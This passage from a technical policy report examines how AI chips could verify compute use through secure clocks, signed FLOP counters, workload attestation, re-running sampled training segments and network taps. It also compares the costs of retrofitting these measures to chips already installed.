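The chip has to sign the random number and the total together, or the operator could attach an old total to a new reply. The verifier then knows the chip took the reading after the server sent the number and before the reply arrived. For the chip in Tokyo, this window was 9.33 milliseconds. A clock that runs fast or slow by 100 parts per million would be off by that much about 93 seconds after it was set.

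Daily checks leave it unclear which reporting period some work belongs to. If the server checks the example fleet at noon on 31 December and again at noon on 1 January, about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP could belong to either year, which is more than a third of the EU threshold. The verifier could count the work in both years, or schedule a check around midnight. If that check took an hour to cover every chip, at most about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP would remain in doubt.

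A missed check does not necessarily leave a gap in the total. If the chip misses a check on Tuesday but responds on Wednesday, the difference between Wednesday's counter reading and the previous one covers both days. The verifier does not need to know whether the chip was off or disconnected, provided that the account is in FLOP and the counter has not lost any work. An on-chip clock is therefore not essential for accounting at a connected site.

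### Isolated sites and long gaps

If inspectors visit an isolated site every six months, the counters record the total compute between visits, about 6 × 10^26 FLOP for the example fleet, but not when the chips did the work. An operator might declare that 10,000 chips each performed 10^21 FLOP on small, unrelated jobs at different times. A clock could show that all of them were busy in the same month, as they would be during a single run of 10^25 FLOP. The hash chain records only the order of entries on each chip, though log heads exchanged between neighbouring chips would recover part of the shared timeline.

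The inspectors could leave one sealed time server in the building instead of relying on 100,000 separate clocks. Every hour, it would sign the time together with the latest head of each chip's log. The Trusted Computing Group describes a similar use of outside time-stamping services, whose occasional signatures let a verifier estimate the times of the entries between them. The inspectors could add such a server long after the chips were made. If an operator disconnected some chips from it, their logs would have stretches without time stamps, which the verifier could count as unexplained.

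Long gaps also happen at connected sites, for instance when an operator says that a chip spent 90 days in storage. If the counter rose during that time, a clock would help date the work, which matters if the gap included New Year. The verifier would not get the evidence any sooner, however.

### Expiry by date and by use

Clocks become more important when a chip has to enforce a rule as well as record its work. Cen and Zhang give the example of film and music licences, which may expire on a certain date or after a certain number of plays. SGX offered trusted time for enforcing the date and a monotonic counter for enforcing the number of plays. Offline licences for AI chips could use either method.

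A licence for 10^21 FLOP needs only a counter. At the speed assumed earlier, the licence would last a busy chip about 29 days. But an idle chip keeps its allowance indefinitely, so an operator could save the licences on 10,000 chips, leave the treaty a year later and use them for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

A licence that expires on a date prevents this kind of saving, but the chip must have the correct date even after months without power. If it can reach a trusted time server, it can request the date at every start by sending a random number, which the server returns in a signed message with the date. The operator could delay this message to make the chip's date fall behind, so the chip should reject a reply that takes more than a few seconds. Once it has the date, the chip needs only a protected oscillator to count the time until expiry. Region locking could work the same way, with a new location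 check at every start.

This method leaves a chip unusable if it restarts when it cannot reach the time server. A regulator might accept that, but a military operator or a remote data centre might not. If chips must be able to restart without outside contact and their licences must still expire on time, they need a protected clock that keeps running without main power. The flexible hardware Petrie and Aarne propose is meant to support promises about future use as well as records of past use, which helps explain why they ask for a reliable real-time clock.

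| Mandate | Is a secure clock on the chip necessary? |
|---|---|
| Location checks only | No |
| Compute accounting with regular checks | No, though it would allow less frequent checks |
| Compute accounting at isolated sites | Only if the verifier needs to date the work and cannot install a sealed time server |
| Licences limited by use | No |
| Licences that expire by date, with a time server available at every start | Only a protected oscillator, with no battery |
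| Licences that expire by date, with restarts allowed offline | Yes, with a battery or another source of backup power |

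## Workload attestation

If three H100s in the same data centre load the same firmware with the same settings, their attestation reports match the same reference values, even if one chip is training a language model, one is answering a chatbot's users and one is simulating the weather. A verifier who read all three reports could not tell which chip was training.

A workload attestation would distinguish them because it is a signed statement of what computation the chip performed. For the training chip, it might state that between 9:00 and 10:00 the chip performed 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP of training, starting from a model with a particular hash. Ansari judges that this use of a chip's security features still needs research and development.

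### A ladder of claims

A verifier may want to know much less or much more than that. Each claim in the table goes further than the one above it.

| Claim | Example | Evidence the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | The chip loaded approved firmware | Signed hashes from startup |
| Amount of arithmetic | The chip performed 10^21 FLOP in December | Signed readings of a secure monotonic counter |
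| Type of work | The work was training, not inference | Signed measurements with a recognisable pattern, or a checked list of the chip's operations |
| Membership of one training run | This chip and 9,999 others trained the same model | Signed records of what each chip received from the others and which earlier model it started from |
| Total compute of that run | Training the model took 10^25 FLOP | The records above for every chip that contributed, with each operation counted once |

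Today's attestation reports support only the top row. A secure FLOP counter would add the next one.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also separates measuring the amount of computation from classifying it. It adds a further category, detailed workload verification, which covers such questions as whether the training data contained instructions for building weapons. Totalling compute does not require this detail, because the verifier has to know that 10,000 chips trained one model but not what the model learned.

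### Recognising the type of work

The least intrusive way to classify a workload is by its outward signs. A large training run keeps many accelerators near a steady peak, and the chips exchange data in regular patterns. The classifiers with the 95% accuracy mentioned earlier were trained to recognise such signs using the MIT Supercloud Dataset. According to Ansari, they used power draw and network bandwidth for the cluster, and core utilisation and memory bandwidth for individual servers.

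Even if the 95% figure holds, the classifier will make many errors. If an operator runs 10,000 jobs, of which 200 are training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both training and non-training jobs, it will flag 190 training jobs and 490 others. Only 28% of the jobs it flags will be training.

The figure also comes from settings where operators cooperated. Ansari reports that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who disguise training as something else, and that accuracy falls when developers spread a run across several cloud companies. Kimpson and colleagues tested evasion, but only with simulated power data, so accuracy against operators who disguise their work is not established.

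Signed measurements would stop the operator from forging the classifier's input, but the operator could still change the work itself. O'Gara and colleagues list two ways to do this: adding irrelevant calculations as noise and splitting a job among data centres.

Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the usage logs and running improved classifiers on them later. An operator who disguises a run in 2027 cannot know what test the verifier will apply in 2029. Keeping the classifier secret would also make evasion harder, but they doubt it could stay secret from a state, and some agreements would require the method to be open.

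In another, stricter design by Petrie and Aarne, the developer declares every operation, such as the multiplication of two matrices, and a guarantee processor beside the accelerator recalculates a random part of each answer. This check can take very little computation. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, while recalculating one of the 100 million numbers in the answer takes about 20,000 FLOP.

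The list of operations makes training easier to recognise, because training also works backwards through the model to adjust its weights. Developers could submit the whole list in advance if the calculation is fixed. Some models use different parts for different inputs, so their developers would have to declare operations as they happen. In either case, a correct answer shows that the chip did the declared work, but the verifier still needs the chip's total computation to check that it did nothing else.

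### Why a run's total depends on the links between chips

If two clusters each perform 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training on separate models, both runs are below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If they train one model together, the run totals 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the threshold. Each chip's count and label look the same in both cases, as with the split run described earlier, because the chip records only its own arithmetic and not the corrections the clusters exchange.

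O'Gara and colleagues point out that the main processor in a data centre server can detect its own connections but may lack information about the rest of the cluster, and that network cards and switches can detect only the devices directly connected to them. Management software can map the whole cluster, but the operator controls it. One remedy is for chips to check each other's cryptographic identities before exchanging data. If they also encrypt the traffic, only a chip with the right key can use it.

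Two weaknesses remain. An operator could tamper with a few devices and use them to carry averaged corrections between clusters that are supposed to be separate, which might cost far less than tampering with every chip. The operator could also avoid the monitored links between accelerators by sending data through the servers' main processors, though this would probably slow training. A complete record therefore has to cover every route into and out of the chip.

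### Counting each operation once

Petrie and Aarne sketch how flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), their proposed governance hardware, could count the FLOP that went into a model trained on many chips. Each accelerator sends and receives all its data through a guarantee processor called an Interlock, perhaps as part of a modified network card. The Interlock keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data its accelerator holds, with a FLOP count for each.

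1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again, which erases any data left from earlier work.
2. Each Interlock creates a new session identifier and sets its own FLOP count to zero.
3. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its Interlock puts its whole list in front of the message.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any chips it did not already have. For chips already on its list, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

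The table follows two chips, A and B. The last row extends Petrie and Aarne's own example.

| Event | List at chip A | List at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A performs another 500 FLOP and sends the result to B | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 |

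When B's result comes back, A's list correctly adds up to 3,000 FLOP. If the chips kept only a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 for a total of 5,000, counting A's work twice. The separate entries prevent this. In the last step, B replaces A's old count of 2,000 with 2,500 instead of adding the two.

When the finished model leaves the cluster, the Interlock can sign the full list as a certificate. If parts of the model leave separately, the verifier can combine their certificates without double counting, because any chip that worked on several parts appears under the same session identifier.

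The total includes all work that could have influenced the model, so it may be too high. If a chip serves a chatbot for a week and then joins a training run without restarting, the chatbot's FLOP count towards the new model. The total can also be too low, because it omits work that never leads to a message. For example, if ten chips each attempt to generate a training example and only the one that succeeds sends its result, the total omits the work of the other nine, although the developer needed all ten attempts.

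Another difficulty is that an accelerator may keep calculating after the Interlock has sent the list but before the rest of the message has left. The Interlock can add an allowance for this extra work to the list and stop the message if the accelerator exceeds the allowance. The error does not build up over many messages, because the receiving chips keep the highest count instead of adding the counts.

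Each chip's entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list of the example fleet's 100,000 accelerators would take about 2.8 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider even a 30 MB list, enough for a million chips, small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. But the list might be larger than some messages, since chips that split one model's calculations also exchange many small partial results. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate machines could summarise groups of chips where necessary.

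### Work disguised as outside data

As mentioned earlier, an operator could bring in the results of other work as "training data". Here it could simply restart the chips and reload a partly trained model, since each session's count starts at zero.

Petrie and Aarne would have the Interlock record the amount and hash of all data from outside. The operator could later match each hash to a statement from an auditor who inspected the data and confirmed that people produced it. The auditor could check random samples instead of reading everything.

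Alternatively, the Interlock could accept only data whose hash an auditor or a public blockchain had recorded some months before. This would slow, but not prevent, an operator from evading a compute limit by restarting from saved models. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if chips stop after 10^26 FLOP and new data must wait three months, the operator would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

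Several runs working in parallel would have to exchange results continually, so even a delay of a few seconds might hinder them. But a chatbot's users would notice such a delay. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data enter without a delay or an explanation, if the Interlock counted them so that they could not add up to a large amount.

### Confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs

Confidential computing, a commercial technology, already contains some of the parts needed for workload attestation. It lets a customer use a cloud company's server without trusting the company with private data. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server that the cloud company's software cannot read or change, and the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with the server. Nvidia introduced the feature with its Hopper GPUs.

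Before the customer sends any secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model, an Nvidia service checks a bundle of signed evidence. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the bundle combines the GPU's own report with measurements from the protected mode of the server's main processor. This covers more software than the GPU's report alone, but it still identifies only the software, not the job it will run. A virtual machine with standard AI software can train a model or answer users, and the customer may load the actual job after the check.

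A verifier could learn more from the same evidence by restricting the software. Petrie and Aarne describe a framework that developers would have to run all their work through. The framework could omit forbidden functions or report what each job did, so an attestation that the chip ran only this framework would reveal something about the work. Developers would have to adapt their programs to it. A framework built from existing AI software might also have security flaws, because that software was not written to resist attack.

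The aims of confidential computing also conflict with those of compute accounting. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia turns off the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode, because outsiders could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A separate development mode leaves them on. To combine privacy with metering, firmware on the GPU would have to keep reading the counters and release only a signed total. Their white paper does not describe this.

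#### From one GPU to a rack

Confidential computing on GPUs already supported work spread over several GPUs by April 2026, when Ansari repeated an earlier assessment that it did not.

| Generation | Largest protected group | Direct links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Eight GPUs | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (HGX B200 and B300) | Eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 main processors | Inside the protected group, according to Nvidia |

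The direct links are NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the eight-GPU modes for Hopper and Blackwell. In an Nvidia forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirms that their eight-GPU B200 systems work.

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain that covers the whole Rubin rack. Nvidia presented this as the first "rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment", according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

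Even a protected rack is small by the standards of a large training run. If each of its GPUs were ten times as fast as the H100 in the earlier examples, the rack would still need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks. A large run therefore has to use multiple racks, and the verifier needs to know which ones worked together.

Encrypted links protect data in transit and can restrict who reads it, but by themselves they do not produce a lasting record of which chip's results went into which model. The Interlock's list would be such a record.

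#### How much it slows the work

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured the slowdown by running the same jobs with and without confidential computing. Their training tests were of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Some adjusted the whole model, and others used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added numbers. The last column of the table shows the extra GPUs an operator would need to make up for the lost speed.

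| Model | GPUs | Method | Speed lost | Extra GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200s (Hopper) | Whole model | 18.0% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200s (Hopper) | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300s (Blackwell) | Whole model | 21.0% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300s (Blackwell) | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |

These are high costs for a verification system. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% if leaders strongly supported the scheme. If costs rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, all four results exceed 20%.

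The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost normal speed. Most of the delay comes from communication, because encrypted data and commands between the main processor and the GPU have to pass through a shared staging area. On the B300, starting one calculation took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4. Exchanges between GPUs also took about 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell. Hopper's exchanges were almost as slow even though it does not encrypt those links, so encryption is probably not the main cause. LoRA slows down more because it does less arithmetic for a similar amount of communication.

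For inference, the delay between successive pieces of text grew by anywhere from about 1% with software adapted to confidential computing to more than 100% with unadapted software serving one user at a time. In Nvidia's own tests, inference ran at up to 98% of normal speed. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the slowdown. But each of their training figures comes from one run per mode, and they did not test more than eight GPUs or train a model from scratch.

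The slowdown may also shrink on Blackwell systems with a compatible main processor, where the hardware can encrypt the traffic directly, without the staging area. A verifier who wanted only a signed FLOP total from the GPU's firmware might not need confidential mode and could then avoid the slowdown, which comes from protecting the data rather than from signing a report.

All of these modes still require physical security, because researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated commercial attestation systems.

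### Re-running samples of the work

A verifier can rely less on the chip's description of a job by repeating part of the job. Shavit proposed this approach for AI rules in 2023, building on proof-of-learning, an earlier method by Jia and colleagues. As Ansari describes the two, a scheme based on them could work like this:

1. At intervals during training, firmware on the chip takes a snapshot of the model's internal numbers and calculates its hash.
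2. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The operator keeps the snapshot and a record of which training data came next.
3. After the run, the verifier picks random segments, each covering the work between two snapshots.
4. A neutral cluster that both sides trust loads the snapshot at the start of a segment, repeats the training and compares the result with the next snapshot.

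The hashes stop the operator from inventing a history after seeing which segments the verifier chose. The neutral cluster keeps the model and data away from the verifier's staff. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, would offer stronger privacy, but Shavit considered them too inefficient at this scale.

The repeated result may differ slightly even if the operator is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of calculation affects the rounding. In one common 16-bit format, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, so adding 1 twice changes nothing. Adding the two 1s first and then adding 2,048 gives 2,050. Thousands of chips may not add their results in the same order every time. A tiny difference changes the hash completely, so the verifier has to use the hash to identify the original snapshot and then compare that snapshot's numbers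 with the repeated result, allowing some tolerance.

#### How many segments to check

Suppose a share *f* of the declared segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false segment is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Share of segments that is false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 0.8% | 373 | 574 |
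| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The middle row describes the example fleet, where 0.8% of a year's work at 40% utilisation is enough for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. If each segment covers 1,000 chip-hours, 373 checks take 373,000 chip-hours, or about 0.04% of the fleet's chip-hours in a year. A neutral cluster of 100 similar chips could finish the checks in about five months, if the model fits in the cluster's memory.

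Shorter segments take less compute to repeat, but the operator has to store more snapshots. A run of 10^25 FLOP contains about 7,000 segments of 1,000 chip-hours. If the model has 400 billion parameters of two bytes each, the snapshots total about 5,600 TB, and a re-run also needs some of the training software's working data. Segments ten times as long would need a tenth of the storage, but each check would take ten times as much compute.

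The formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If half of the false segments pass the check, the verifier needs 748 checks instead of 373 for the same 95% chance. The real detection rate is hard to estimate because, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, testing for code and data designed to fool this kind of check is still an unsolved problem. An operator might write a climate simulation with training disguised inside it. The re-run would reproduce it perfectly, and someone would have to examine the code to notice that the label was false.

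If an operator trains a secret model alongside the declared one, every declared segment is still true, so *f* is zero. Re-running those segments will not find the hidden work, and only the chips' total compute could reveal it.

### What has to be in the silicon

The secret key and the circuits that measure the firmware have to be built into the chip from the beginning, as they are in the H100. The hardware also has to prevent the operator from changing the activity counters, which the H100 might not do.

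Traffic between chips is the clearest case for dedicated circuits. When the H100 was Nvidia's leading chip, it could encrypt its connection to the server but not its NVLink connections. O'Gara and colleagues expected that protecting work spread over several GPUs would probably require encryption circuits at the NVLink ports. Blackwell has these circuits and, according to the Nvidia forum thread, encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed. New firmware cannot add the circuits to Hopper chips such as the H100, although a device outside the chip could monitor some of its traffic.

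The remaining parts are mostly software and rules, which researchers can develop after the chips are in use. They include the classifiers, the format of the FLOP list, the treatment of outside data and the method for re-running segments. The chip only has to accept signed updates and report which version it is running. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring signatures from a set number of parties for each update, so that no government could change the rules alone.

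New firmware might therefore allow Hopper chips already in data centres to support claims about how much each chip calculated and, less reliably, what type of work it did. The verifier would have to use external monitoring or re-run the declared work to establish which chips trained the same model and how much computation the run took.

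## The cost of extending a mandate when provisions are missing

Location checks cost very little compared with the chips they cover. Compute accounting would cost more. The extra cost depends on whether a chip already has the required functions, external equipment can provide them, or the chip has to be replaced.

### What location checks cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only timing scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. If it covered a million chips for four years, the cost would be at most 25 cents per chip per year. The estimate assumes that the chips need no new hardware. Protecting their keys against physical attack would cost extra, and investigating chips that fail the location check presumably would too.

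On-site inspections cost more but are still cheap. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates their cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That would pay for about 70 inspections a month, enough for a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months if auditors visit larger sites more often. These figures imply roughly $3,000 per inspection and an average price of $50,000 per chip.

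The visits have to be random, because an operator who knows the date can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared physical inspections with timed pings. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) includes an interview with one of them, Jacob Feldgoise. The researchers judged methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only inspections and pings met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET nevertheless recommends a small number of inspections alongside the pings. The ranking applies only to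 finding smuggled chips. In compute accounting, inspectors would also have work that pings cannot do, such as checking seals and cables.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost the US government. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) covers the version of the bill that the House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved in March 2026. CBO expects the Bureau of Industry and Security to need ten more staff at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

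The $12 million does not include what exporters would spend on the mechanisms. CBO does not count conditions on an export licence as a mandate, because nobody is entitled to a licence. It did count the bill's requirement that companies without a licence supply information on request, and expected this to cost them less than the $214 million legal threshold for private-sector mandates.

### Sorting the chips already in use

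Suppose a government adopts a location-only mandate now and decides in 2030 that it also wants compute accounting. By then, operators will have installed many chips that lack one or more of the four provisions. The cost of including each chip in the accounting depends on which provisions it lacks.

| | The chip has the function but does not expose it | Outside equipment can stand in | Nothing can stand in |
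|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | New firmware | Sealed enclosures, network taps, sensors and inspectors | A new chip, or leaving the old one uncounted |
| Money | Development and testing, shared among all chips of that model | Equipment and staff for every server or site | The value of the chips retired early |
| Time | Probably months | Months at best, longer for untested equipment | Several years |
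| Performance | Probably a slight loss | A small loss for some methods, unmeasured for others | None on the new chips |
| Assurance | Limited by physical attacks and by trust in the manufacturer | Depends on guarding the site | Potentially high, but only for the new chips |

One chip may need more than one remedy. For example, new firmware could let an H100 produce a signed FLOP total, but showing which other chips it worked with would require outside equipment.

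### New firmware for existing functions

The H100 already has activity counters and an attestation key, and new firmware might combine them into a signed total. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what this would cost. The main expense would be engineers' time to write, secure and test the firmware. Every chip of the same model can run it, so the cost per chip falls as more operators install it.

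Installing the update would take little time. If each of the 100,000 chips in the example fleet lost an hour to the installation and restart, the operator would lose 100,000 chip-hours, or 0.011% of the year's total. Monthly updates would raise this to 0.14%.

Nvidia's location service roughly indicates how long development takes. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the location feature as an unreleased, optional software update that Nvidia had demonstrated privately in the preceding months. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A usage meter would need longer testing, because a counting error could make an honest operator appear to be cheating.

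Older chips may be left out. According to TRT World, Nvidia expected to start with Blackwell and was exploring support for Hopper and its predecessor, Ampere. The released service monitors Hopper chips but does not attest them. Nvidia added the on-chip root of trust only with Hopper, so no update can make an Ampere chip's signatures as trustworthy as an H100's.

It is also unclear how much of the work Nvidia has already done. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, describes all of Fleet Intelligence's telemetry as signed with the credential in the chip. Nvidia's diagram, described earlier, shows no such step. If firmware on the GPU signed the readings before the server received them, most of a basic meter would already exist. If software on the server had the GPU sign whatever numbers it supplied,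 the signature would show that a genuine GPU was present but not that the numbers were true.

The manufacturer has to cooperate in any case, because the chip accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. That is a modest obstacle for a US regulator, but a foreign government may not trust the firmware. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, which Nvidia denies.

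### Sealed servers, network cards and sensors

If firmware cannot supply a function, the verifier can look for it outside the chip. Manufacturers could build Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor, the small computer that meters an accelerator, into new products. A retrofitted one would have to fit around hardware already in use.

An H100 exchanges data with up to seven others in its server over NVLink, and a processor attached to the server's outside connections cannot see those exchanges. The simplest arrangement is therefore to treat the whole eight-chip server as one unit:

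1. Inspectors open the server, compare its chips with the register and look for connections that should not be there.
2. Technicians route every outside data link through the guarantee processor and fit sensors that measure the power the accelerators draw.
3. They close the server inside a tamper-evident enclosure, and the inspectors record the pattern of its seal.
4. The guarantee processor keeps a monotonic counter, a log and a clock in its own protected storage and signs its records with its own key.
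5. Inspectors return without warning to compare the seal with their record.

This gives the verifier three of the four provisions even if the accelerators have none of them. The count is less exact than one made inside the chip, because the processor has to estimate FLOP from power and traffic unless it can read trustworthy activity counters. The processor can record what enters and leaves the server, which helps connect the jobs in one training run. But the verifier would still have to repeat some of the work to learn what happened inside the server.

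There seems to be no published price for such an enclosure. The total cost would depend on the number of servers, the cost of each box and processor, changes to the cooling, and the frequency of repairs. The example fleet fills 12,500 eight-chip servers, and its chips would cost $5 billion at $50,000 each. Every $1,000 spent per server would add $12.5 million, or 0.25% of the value of the chips.

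Repairs could be the larger burden. Replacing a faulty part means breaking the seal, and an inspector has to be there to see what goes in. If technicians opened each server once a year on average, inspectors would have to attend 34 openings a day. Cooling is also a problem because a sealed server still needs holes for air or liquid, and an attacker could get in through any of them.

Routine seal checks are easier because inspectors can check a random sample of servers. An operator would have to tamper with at least 100 of the 12,500 servers to hide a run of 10^25 FLOP over a year at 40% utilisation. A random sample of about 370 servers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

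Repurposing network cards would be less disruptive than adding a box to every link, because the cards already sit between the servers and the network. Some data-centre network cards contain processors that run separately from the server. With suitable firmware, such a card could count and hash the data passing through it, keep the log and sign the result.

But the card would miss traffic over NVLink and anything sent through a second card, so inspectors would still have to check the cabling. The cost depends mainly on whether the installed cards have a root of trust and enough spare capacity. If they don't, the operator may have to buy up to one new card per accelerator.

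Power sensors interfere least with the server. The supply-current detector described earlier can recognise undeclared work from a chip's current draw. Monitoring every accelerator in the example fleet would take 100,000 sensors. Using one per server would reduce that to 12,500, but it would be harder to detect a single busy chip among seven idle ones. Either way, each sensor needs its own key and a seal, and the verifier cannot get an exact FLOP count from its readings.

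The timed puzzles that Monfared and colleagues tried on unmodified GPUs, described earlier, cost even less, because the verifier needs only software and a little of the GPU's time. Frequent puzzles would shorten the gaps between tests but take more time from legitimate work, and they still would not produce a record of what the GPU did.

### Tapping the network and repeating the work

The most detailed retrofit proposal is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. It describes a system for rival governments that do not trust each other's electronics. The system monitors the data going into and out of a group of servers and does not rely on any function of the AI chips themselves.

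1. Inspectors make sure that a group of servers, or pod, can communicate with the outside only over known optical fibres.
2. A network tap on each fibre receives a copy of the traffic. It cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block without interpreting it and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The operator gets a copy of everything the tap sends. It calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap tried to leak anything else.
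4. The operator keeps the original traffic and a list of the jobs to which each part belongs.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching traffic into isolated computers inside its own data centre.
6. Those computers check the traffic against the hashes, repeat the declared computation and compare the answers. They release a verdict only if they all agree.

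At least three sets of computers, each from a different supply chain, do the checking. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third. To cheat undetected, one side would have to make all of them produce the same wrong verdict. Cankaya expects the checking equipment to be small, possibly only three server racks.

The hashes work as a tamper-evident log because the operator cannot rewrite records that the verifier already holds. The tap does not need a clock because both sides note when each hash arrives. Cankaya leaves time stamps out of the tap's messages because a compromised tap could hide stolen data in their last digits. Repeating the work replaces workload attestation.

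The taps cannot count operations. A chip could train a model for a month without sending anything out of the pod, so there would be no traffic to hash until the operator retrieved the result. Cankaya therefore adds other defences, such as accounting for the computing resources used and wiping memory.

To wipe a pod, the verifier fills its memory with random data, which cannot be compressed, and then asks for pieces of that data at unpredictable positions. If the operator has kept a secret model in memory, there is no room for all the random data, and some answers will be late or wrong. Filling a pod's working memory takes tens of minutes, and filling solid-state drives takes hours. A half-hour wipe every week would take up 0.3% of the pod's time.

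Timing also helps show where the data is. A server takes roughly 100 nanoseconds to read its own main memory, but one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. To Cankaya's knowledge, though, nobody has shown that a network probe can tell these two cases apart.

#### Why training is harder to monitor

A model that answers users can run in a pod of a few hundred accelerators. The heavy traffic between chips stays inside the pod, and mostly text and files cross its boundary. Training a large model takes many more chips that constantly exchange data, so the verifier has to enclose the entire cluster or tap the much faster links inside it.

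Those links carry so much data that the taps would probably have to sample it at random. It is not yet certain that simple optical splitters will work at these speeds under realistic conditions. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is investigating this.

The difficulty matters because large training runs are what compute accounting has to find. The verifier could reduce the cost by dividing the chips by declared use. Pods that serve a declared model would need taps only at their boundaries, and only chips that the operator had declared for training would need the expensive internal taps. This works only if the pods are properly isolated, since otherwise they could train together over an untapped link.

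#### What would set the price

Cankaya wants the retrofit to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets for making it politically and commercially acceptable, not estimates of its cost. For a pod of 256 accelerators costing $50,000 each, the 10% target would allow up to $1.28 million for the taps, the guarding and a share of the checking equipment, and the 1% target would allow up to $128,000.

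The cost depends on the number and speed of the tapped links, how long the operator has to store the traffic, how much work the verifier repeats, and how many guards and inspectors the site needs. Repeating the work should be a small part of the total. In the earlier example, enough checks for a 95% chance of detection used about 0.04% of the fleet's chip-hours. Storage could cost much more. Cankaya separately estimates the cost of taps on a data centre's outer links, assuming that total traffic is at most about a hundred times the expected traffic with users. The actual makeup of that traffic is still unknown.

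Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months. Parts of the technology are already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, for instance, used 60 devices to copy, time-stamp and capture traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network. But Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes data as the design requires. The filters that would strip hidden messages from the traffic exist only as a research prototype on a programmable network switch, and a treaty would probably need a simpler, purpose-built device. The full system would also have to survive testing by people trying to break it, so installing it within a few months from today looks optimistic.

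In return, the verifier would not have to trust the AI chips. Cankaya doubts that two rival states could ever rely on the same complex chip. Researchers have demonstrated malicious changes to silicon that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. After three decades of work on electronics for nuclear treaties, the only chips both sides could trust were extremely simple ones.

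If Cankaya is right, a rival government might insist on taps even for new chips with all four provisions. Part of the retrofit money would then have to be spent anyway, so the missing provisions would add less than the full price of the retrofit to the cost of a treaty. A regulator checking companies in its own country may be willing to trust a signature from Nvidia's hardware, in which case the missing provisions would add the full price.

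### Chips that have to be replaced

Compute accounting cannot cover some chips at a reasonable cost. An operator may refuse to let inspectors into a military data centre, and without access nobody can install taps or check seals. Other chips may be too old to sign a trustworthy record and too scattered to guard.

The verifier may not even know where a chip is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. At 40% utilisation, the median amount could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP a year, more than 800 times the EU threshold. No single operator has all of these chips, but a hidden run would need only 800 of them.

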